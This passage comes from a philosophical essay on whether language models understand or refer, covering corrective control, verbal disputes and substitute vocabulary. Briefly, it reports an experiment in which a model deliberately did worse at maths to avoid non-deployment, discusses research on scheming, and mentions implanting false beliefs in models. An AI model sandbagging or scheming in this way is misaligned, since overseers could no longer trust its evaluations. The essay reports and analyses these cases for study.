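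Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome such comparisons as a way to separate what language and the senses each contribute to concepts. A later study, cited in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, makes the gap harder to interpret because further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. The models may already have learned most of the relevant information from text and needed only a little help to use it, or the training may have taught them how people tend to fill in such questionnaires.

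A model that misjudges how much people smell flowers can still refer to flowers. A botanist born without a sense of smell might misjudge it too, but she would still know what a flower is and could find one. The ratings show that models' concepts differ from typical human ones in particular ways. These differences matter for Moore's view, which requires internal representations similar to a speaker's, but much less for a criterion based on picking things out.

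### Reference without a way to catch new mistakes

People can usually find out that they are wrong about something in several ways, such as looking again, measuring it or asking someone else. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, uses the term "corrective control" for the means of detecting and repairing a new mistake, and argues that a system can refer to things without it. Corrective control belongs to a whole arrangement, which may include a model, its tools and the people who check its work.

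Suppose a programmer asks a model to use a software library whose developers renamed one of its functions last week. A model that answers from memory will use the old name. Its words may refer to the library perfectly well, but nothing about last week's change can reach its answer. If the model can run the code, it will get an error message and can correct the name. The example meets Reynolds's five conditions for corrective control:

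- **Target access.** The change to the library affects what happens when the code runs.
- **Detectability.** The arrangement can register that something is wrong, in this case from the error message.
- **Independence.** The check does not simply repeat the model's mistake, because the computer that runs the code does not rely on the model's memory.
- **Attribution.** The message is specific enough to guide a correction, since it names the missing function.
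- **Uptake.** The model can change the code in time for the correction to be useful.

An arrangement needs all five to have corrective control. If a separate monitor correctly reports when a thermometer's readings drift, but everyone ignores the reports, the arrangement has no uptake and so lacks corrective control.

A model trained on text benefits from corrections people made in the past, provided those corrections concerned the facts. A model trained on propaganda learns changes that writers made to please an audience. Training that rewards code for passing tests is better in this respect, but it doesn't let the model detect new mistakes after training ends. A user who corrects a chatbot may improve its answers for the rest of the conversation, but the next user gets the old mistake again.

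Reynolds applies this to Bender and Koller's octopus and to Izzy, the man in the sensory deprivation chamber. Whether or not their words refer, both depend on what comes through a cable or a screen, so neither can correct a mistake that doesn't show up in the messages they receive.

The argument is convincing about correction, but correction is not understanding, and Reynolds does not claim it is. A retired pharmacist with no access to new research still understands the drugs she used to dispense. A thermometer that corrected its own drift would have corrective control but would hardly understand temperature. The argument matters for the criterion if the range of situations includes changes after training. In that case, a model that answers only from memory will not reliably pick out the current version of the library, even if its words refer to it.

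Reynolds proposes several experiments that could count against the theory. In one, a medical system answers some questions that depend on written guidelines and others that depend on a patient's present condition. Access to records should mainly improve its answers about the guidelines, and a measuring instrument should mainly improve its answers about the patient. If access to records alone improved both kinds of answer equally, that would be evidence against the distinction between records and measurement as sources of correction.

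Another experiment concerns Reynolds's prediction that a checker will be more useful for correction when its mistakes overlap less with the model's. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and two checkers each misjudge 100 of the answers. One checker comes from the same family as the model and catches 20 of the wrong answers but accepts the other 80. The other was trained separately and catches 90 but accepts 10. However, the separately trained checker also rejects 90 correct answers, compared with 20 for the related one, so a fair test has to count false alarms as well.

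A simpler theory might explain such results by how much relevant information each system receives. Reynolds accepts that the more complicated account fails if the simpler one predicts new cases equally well. Reynolds has so far tested the comparison only on simulated data, so we don't yet know whether the theory predicts how real systems behave.

### Four combinations of picking out and reasoning

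The evidence so far can be sorted by whether someone or something picks a property out reliably and whether it reasons well about that property. This sorting uses picking out because the criterion requires it. If a word's history were enough for reference, the words in all four of the following cases would refer:

- **Picks out and reasons well:** a sighted adult with the word "yellow".
- **Picks out but reasons poorly:** ORL, with the names of the objects she saw.
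- **Reasons well but does not pick out:** a person blind from birth with the word "yellow".
- **Does neither:** a model that can recite a definition of "slant rhyme" but can neither recognise examples nor use the definition, which is an extreme version of what Mancoridis and colleagues found.

The table applies the main views to these cases, some of which their supporters did not discuss.

| View | Sighted adult | ORL | Person blind from birth | Model that only recites |
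|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referential-success criterion | Understands | Understands, where she is reliable | No verdict | No verdict |
| Harnad | Understands | Has names with reduced meaning | Understands through other words | Does not understand |
| Brandom | Has the concept | Has it only if she can still draw enough inferences | Has the concept | Lacks it |
| Peacocke | Has the concept | Has it only partly, if at all | Lacks it if recognition by sight is required | Lacks it |
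| Block's two factors | Has both | Linked to the world, with a reduced internal role | Rich internal role, with no link through sight | Almost no internal role |
| Marconi | Both competences | Mainly referential | Mainly inferential | Neither |
| Interpretivism | Understands | Understands as much as her other behaviour supports | Understands a good deal | Does not understand |

Some views do not fit the table because their verdicts depend on other facts. Searle holds that running a program is never enough for understanding, so his answer would change if the blind person were replaced with a text-only model that reasoned equally well. Harnad's answer would change too, but Block would still find a rich internal role. Fodor would ask whether the person and the model each have a state with the right lawlike link to the property and can think with that state. Teleosemantics and the historical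 account of words are theories of what states and words refer to, and do not cover understanding.

ORL's case is the most direct test of the criterion, because she meets it, while on most of the other views it is unclear whether she understands. A defender of the criterion could require reliability in more situations, such as choosing a tool for an unfamiliar job. If ORL failed at that, she would no longer meet the criterion, but the test would then be measuring her knowledge of tools as well as her ability to pick them out.

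The blind participants are consistent with the criterion, but they are a problem for Armstrong's further suggestion that understanding varies with how well an internal state predicts a property. A cheap colour sensor can identify a yellow banana almost every time, whereas half of the blind participants did not say that bananas are yellow. By Armstrong's measure, the sensor understands yellow better than they do, even though only they can explain why two stop signs should be the same colour.

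## Words used in place of "understanding", and whether the dispute is about a word

A supporter of the referential-success criterion and a follower of Brandom can agree on everything ORL could and could not do and still disagree about whether she understood the names of the objects she saw. That disagreement may be only about what "understand" means.

### Chalmers's test

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He starts from an example by William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the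 two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

His test has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that was part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If there is none, it was probably verbal.

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers bans the disputed word and replaces it with numbered terms. Here, understanding₁ could mean picking out a property reliably, and understanding₂ could mean reasoning well with the concept. Both parties can accept that ORL had plenty of understanding₁ and had lost much of her understanding₂. They might still disagree about whether she could choose a tool for an unfamiliar job, which an experiment could settle.

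The test has an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and involve only words for especially basic concepts.

Chalmers holds that two English speakers can have a verbal dispute about "understanding" even if, as Putnam and Burge argued, their community fixes what they both mean by it. They may be arguing only because one of them is wrong about the word's meaning. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that his method of numbering a word's definitions assumes we control what our words mean, and that it lacks an account of topics. For example, if Harnad defines understanding by feeling and Armstrong defines it by prediction, numbering the definitions does not show whether they are rival accounts of one thing or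 accounts of two different things.

### What the substitutes commit a speaker to

Many researchers already avoid "understands", but the words they use instead make different claims.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, use probes to look for "belief-like representations". Saying that a model "encodes" a property means only that its activity contains information about the property. If a good probe does no better than chance on new examples, that is evidence against it. Saying that the model "tracks" the property also means that some state of the model changes when the property does, so it is evidence against tracking if the property changes and the state stays the same. "Represents" usually means more, including that the model uses the information and that the state can be wrong. Harding's tests check for these.

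Marconi's word "competence" names an ability, and safety researchers more often say "capability". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a capability, being able to do something, from a propensity, a tendency to attempt it. A success that luck cannot explain establishes a capability, whatever mechanism produced it. Failure is weaker evidence that a capability is missing, because a model may do badly on purpose. In one experiment the paper describes, a model did worse at mathematics after learning that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. To show that a model lacks a capability, researchers therefore need repeated failures in conditions where it has every reason to succeed.

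"Latent knowledge" means what a system knows but its questioners cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowledge" in its everyday sense and treats a system's beliefs as a causal model, a set of variables joined by arrows. An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it is the one the system's own model makes most probable. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will therefore occasionally be honest but wrong. Using the term implies that the system has a best guess, which its answers may not reveal.

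A change in the situation can provide evidence against such a claim. In one of their examples, a weather program learns that a station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If the program still reports that there is no wind, it probably lacks a model of how the reading depends on the gauge. Ordinary questions are less informative. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. The training may instead produce something like the reporter that works out what a person watching the vault would believe.

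They also rely on a theorem by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt that makes Armstrong's claim about regulators more precise. In almost all environments, as a system approaches the best possible performance under every change to its surroundings, its model approaches the true causal model. The theorem covers systems whose decisions affect only their score, and it requires far more reliability than any test could confirm.

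AI laboratories use the prefix "functional" in phrases such as "functional emotions" and "functional introspection". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that a system's abilities can support "functional" descriptions of goals, memory or inference, but treat stronger claims about understanding or consciousness as a separate matter. A model has functional introspection if its reports about an internal state depend on that state. An experimenter could test this by changing the state without leaving any clue in the text. If the reports stayed the same, that would count against the claim. The prefix is ambiguous. For a functionalist, whatever plays the role of fear is fear, so "functional fear" is just fear. Other writers use the prefix to leave open whether the model feels anything, or to suggest that it doesn't.

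Moore has a section headed "Sorta Understands != Understands" ("!=" means "is not equal to"). He grants that models understand parts of language, though not as people understand each other. This commits him to very little until he lists the parts, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that would refute "the model sorta understands language". He made some more testable predictions in 2022, for example that a model trained on text and still images would do badly when asked whether someone could remove a certain block without toppling a tower.

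### Quasi-belief

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the models people converse with are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, by an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretivists define belief itself in this way. Chalmers's quasi-interpretivism applies the definition only to quasi-belief and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. The abstract of his May 2026 lecture accordingly calls language models "at least" quasi-agents. A claim that a system has a quasi-belief is false if the system's behaviour is too inconsistent to be interpreted that way.

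Some alignment researchers adopted the term "quasi-belief" in 2026 because their discussions of what a model believed kept turning into arguments about whether a model could believe anything. For example, whether a coding model takes its program to be for Linux or Windows affects which library functions it will call, and a programmer can investigate that without a theory of belief. But the researchers worried that the term's meaning would change as it spread. People could easily take "we are setting aside whether this is a real belief" to mean "the model has no real beliefs", which needs a separate argument. A critic among them complained that "quasi" makes a model's states sound roughly like human beliefs, when the two may match closely in one context and differ greatly in another.

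Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it is talking to, although ELIZA seems to differ in kind from a language model. He thinks we eventually have to decide whether a model has real desires. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a reason to look beyond behaviour. Developers train language models to reproduce human conversation, so imitation is a rival explanation of what the models say, whereas nobody thinks an injured animal learned to show pain by copying others. This explanation, like Titus's, is weaker for coding, where the code has to work.

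### The case for cautious wording

Long before language models existed, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he called these names wishful mnemonics because they treat the programmer's hopes for the program as fact. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts his suggestion to call the main loop "G0034" instead and see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that stores the statement "happiness is a state of mind". After renaming, the statement becomes "happiness is a G1073", and the program looks much less impressive.

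Researchers also name the states they find inside neural networks, so the test still applies. If someone renamed the Golden Gate Bridge feature "feature 1073", its responses to Greek text and photographs would still be evidence, but readers would be less inclined to think that it stands for the bridge and nothing else.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. He recommends repeatedly stepping back to recall how the models work. A person could follow this advice and still conclude that a model knows something.

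Human-like descriptions have become more common in research. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured this by covering up each mention of a system in a sentence and using a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The sentence's score is

log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

so a score above zero means that a human pronoun fits better. They counted the abstracts with at least one such sentence among 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The share rose from 34% to 40% over the two years, and among papers on large language models from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection on language technology it had risen from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

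These figures measure how often researchers write this way, not how often they are wrong. Ibrahim and Cheng do not propose banning human comparisons, which they credit with useful ideas, such as having a model work through a problem in steps. But they argue that these comparisons also lead researchers to neglect alternatives, such as letting a model reason in its internal vectors without producing words.

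Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, give an example of how such descriptions can mislead. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. She may have been making up a name for the swan, or she may have been signing for the water and then for the bird. Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long, and in it he begged repeatedly for an orange.

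Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers do not want. They say this research often relies on striking anecdotes and lacks control conditions. One paper they quote states that transcripts make it clear that "models understand that they are scheming". A transcript shows what a model wrote before it acted, but researchers disagree about whether that text reflects how the model reached its decision. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

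Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied a separate question, whether wording affects the public, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, after excluding those who did badly on a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. Most read about language models or recommendation systems, described in either human-like or plainer words. For example, one version said nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A group of 97 instead read warnings about catastrophic risks.

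With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that wording had no effect, and one was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one, about whether AI will equal human teachers, weakly favoured an effect. The warnings did change opinions, and the results for AI's overall impact on society were 147,324 times more probable if the warnings had an effect than if they had none. So opinions could change in one sitting, but wording had little effect on them. The study can't rule out a gradual effect over years of reading, and it does not address McDermott's main worry that researchers mislead themselves.

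### The case for plain mental words

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence for speaking plainly. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. They assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

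For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They remained accurate for kinds of wording and subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the method. One kind of prompt told the model to act if the probability was above 20%. Another offered a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one if it did not, which is also worth taking when the probability p is above 20% (4p > 1 − p). The strongest models responded to the two prompts in almost the same way. Weaker models were often more reluctant to bet, and their behaviour was harder to predict, so the method does not find coherent beliefs in every model.

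A sceptic can accept all of this and say that Smolin and Wilder measured quasi-beliefs, as they concede. All the tasks also concerned yes-or-no facts. Still, we can predict many different answers from "the model thinks this patient probably has kidney disease", but none from "the model encodes kidney disease" until someone adds how the model uses the information.

Cautious wording can also suggest a difference that nobody has found. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM* says that models lack crisp beliefs and have a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies". But people also contradict themselves when a question is rephrased, and we still say they have beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable meaning to whether models "genuinely believe" facts that researchers have implanted. The fact should affect the model's reasoning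 on related matters, survive challenges, and resemble ordinary knowledge in the model's internal activity. Facts implanted by training on documents written to fit them often met this standard, while facts stated only in the prompt did not.

Even a plain word such as "believes" needs the right subject. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case and then asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came first. "The model believes this player is the werewolf" may therefore be true in one conversation and false in another. This fits Chalmers's view that people talk to an entity tied to the memory of a conversation.

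### One claim in five vocabularies

Suppose someone says, "The model understands deception," and we test this with two stories. In both, a seller falsely tells a buyer that a car has never been in a crash. The seller knows the statement is false in one story and believes it is true in the other. A model that detects only falsehood will treat the two stories alike.

| Vocabulary | Rewritten claim | Test it invites |
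|---|---|---|
| Represents | An internal state carries information about whether a speaker is deceiving someone, and the model uses it | Find the state with a probe, change it, and see whether the model's account of the seller changes but its account of the car does not |
| Capability | The model can identify deceivers and can mislead a listener when told to | Give it many new stories and a bluffing game, with sincere mistakes as controls |
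| Latent knowledge | The model has a best guess about who is deceiving whom, even where its evaluators can't tell | Use cases where the experimenters know the truth and the evaluators have been fooled |
| Functional | A state arises from evidence of an intention to mislead, and leads to doubts about what the speaker says next | Vary the evidence and check whether the doubts follow |
| Quasi-belief | The model behaves as if it believes that the seller wants the buyer to be wrong | Infer the belief from some answers and predict the rest, including whether the model would advise the buyer to pay for an inspection |

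A model could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it might bluff well in a game but still accept whatever its evaluators accept. None of the five versions is a claim about the model's propensity to deceive.

Chalmers's method allows more than one word to be banned, and "deception" may have to be banned along with "understands". Summerfield and colleagues define deception as an attempt to mislead with untrue information. If the seller truthfully says that no previous owner has complained, knowing that the only previous owner died in the crash, he does not deceive anyone by that definition, though most people would say he does. Two researchers could disagree about a model's answer to this story only because they define deception differently.

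### What survives the ban

If we ban the word "understands", little remains to dispute about the cat program. Everyone can agree that it labels cats correctly in certain pictures and can do nothing else with the label. Much of the disagreement about ORL and the blind participants also disappears.

Disagreements about untested situations and about mechanisms remain even without the word "understands". Moore expects a system that works differently from people to make unfamiliar mistakes, while someone impressed by its record may expect it to keep succeeding, and they can wait for the results. On mechanisms, Titus and Grzankowski make different claims about whether statistics of word positions are enough to explain what models do, and the simulated town with contaminated wells could show whether a model's state tracks the germ or the diarists' opinions.

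Chalmers's test, which bans a disputed word and checks whether any disagreement remains, can't show whether the dispute about reference is verbal. A teleosemanticist and an interpretivist agree on Swampman's history and on everything he will do, but disagree over whether his first "coffee" thought is about coffee. If we ban "about" and "refers" as well, they can still describe causes, selection and behaviour, and they agree on all of those. The test would give this result if their dispute was verbal, but also if aboutness is a basic concept that they need to state their disagreement.

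Harnad's disagreement with a functionalist is more clearly still there when the word "understands" is banned. They can still disagree about whether a robot that uses every word correctly feels anything, and neither side regards that as a matter of definition. But Harnad can no longer state his further claim that the feeling is part of understanding.

Some disputes are about what people should do. Leighton holds that a person can be held to account for a claim and a model cannot. Someone who disagrees may want to treat a chatbot's medical advice as a commitment by the model or its developer. Chalmers points out that even a verbal question can matter when a law or contract depends on the word. If a hospital's rules required anyone who explains an operation to a patient to understand it, the hospital would have to decide whether a chatbot qualified, and banning the word "understand" would not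 settle that question.
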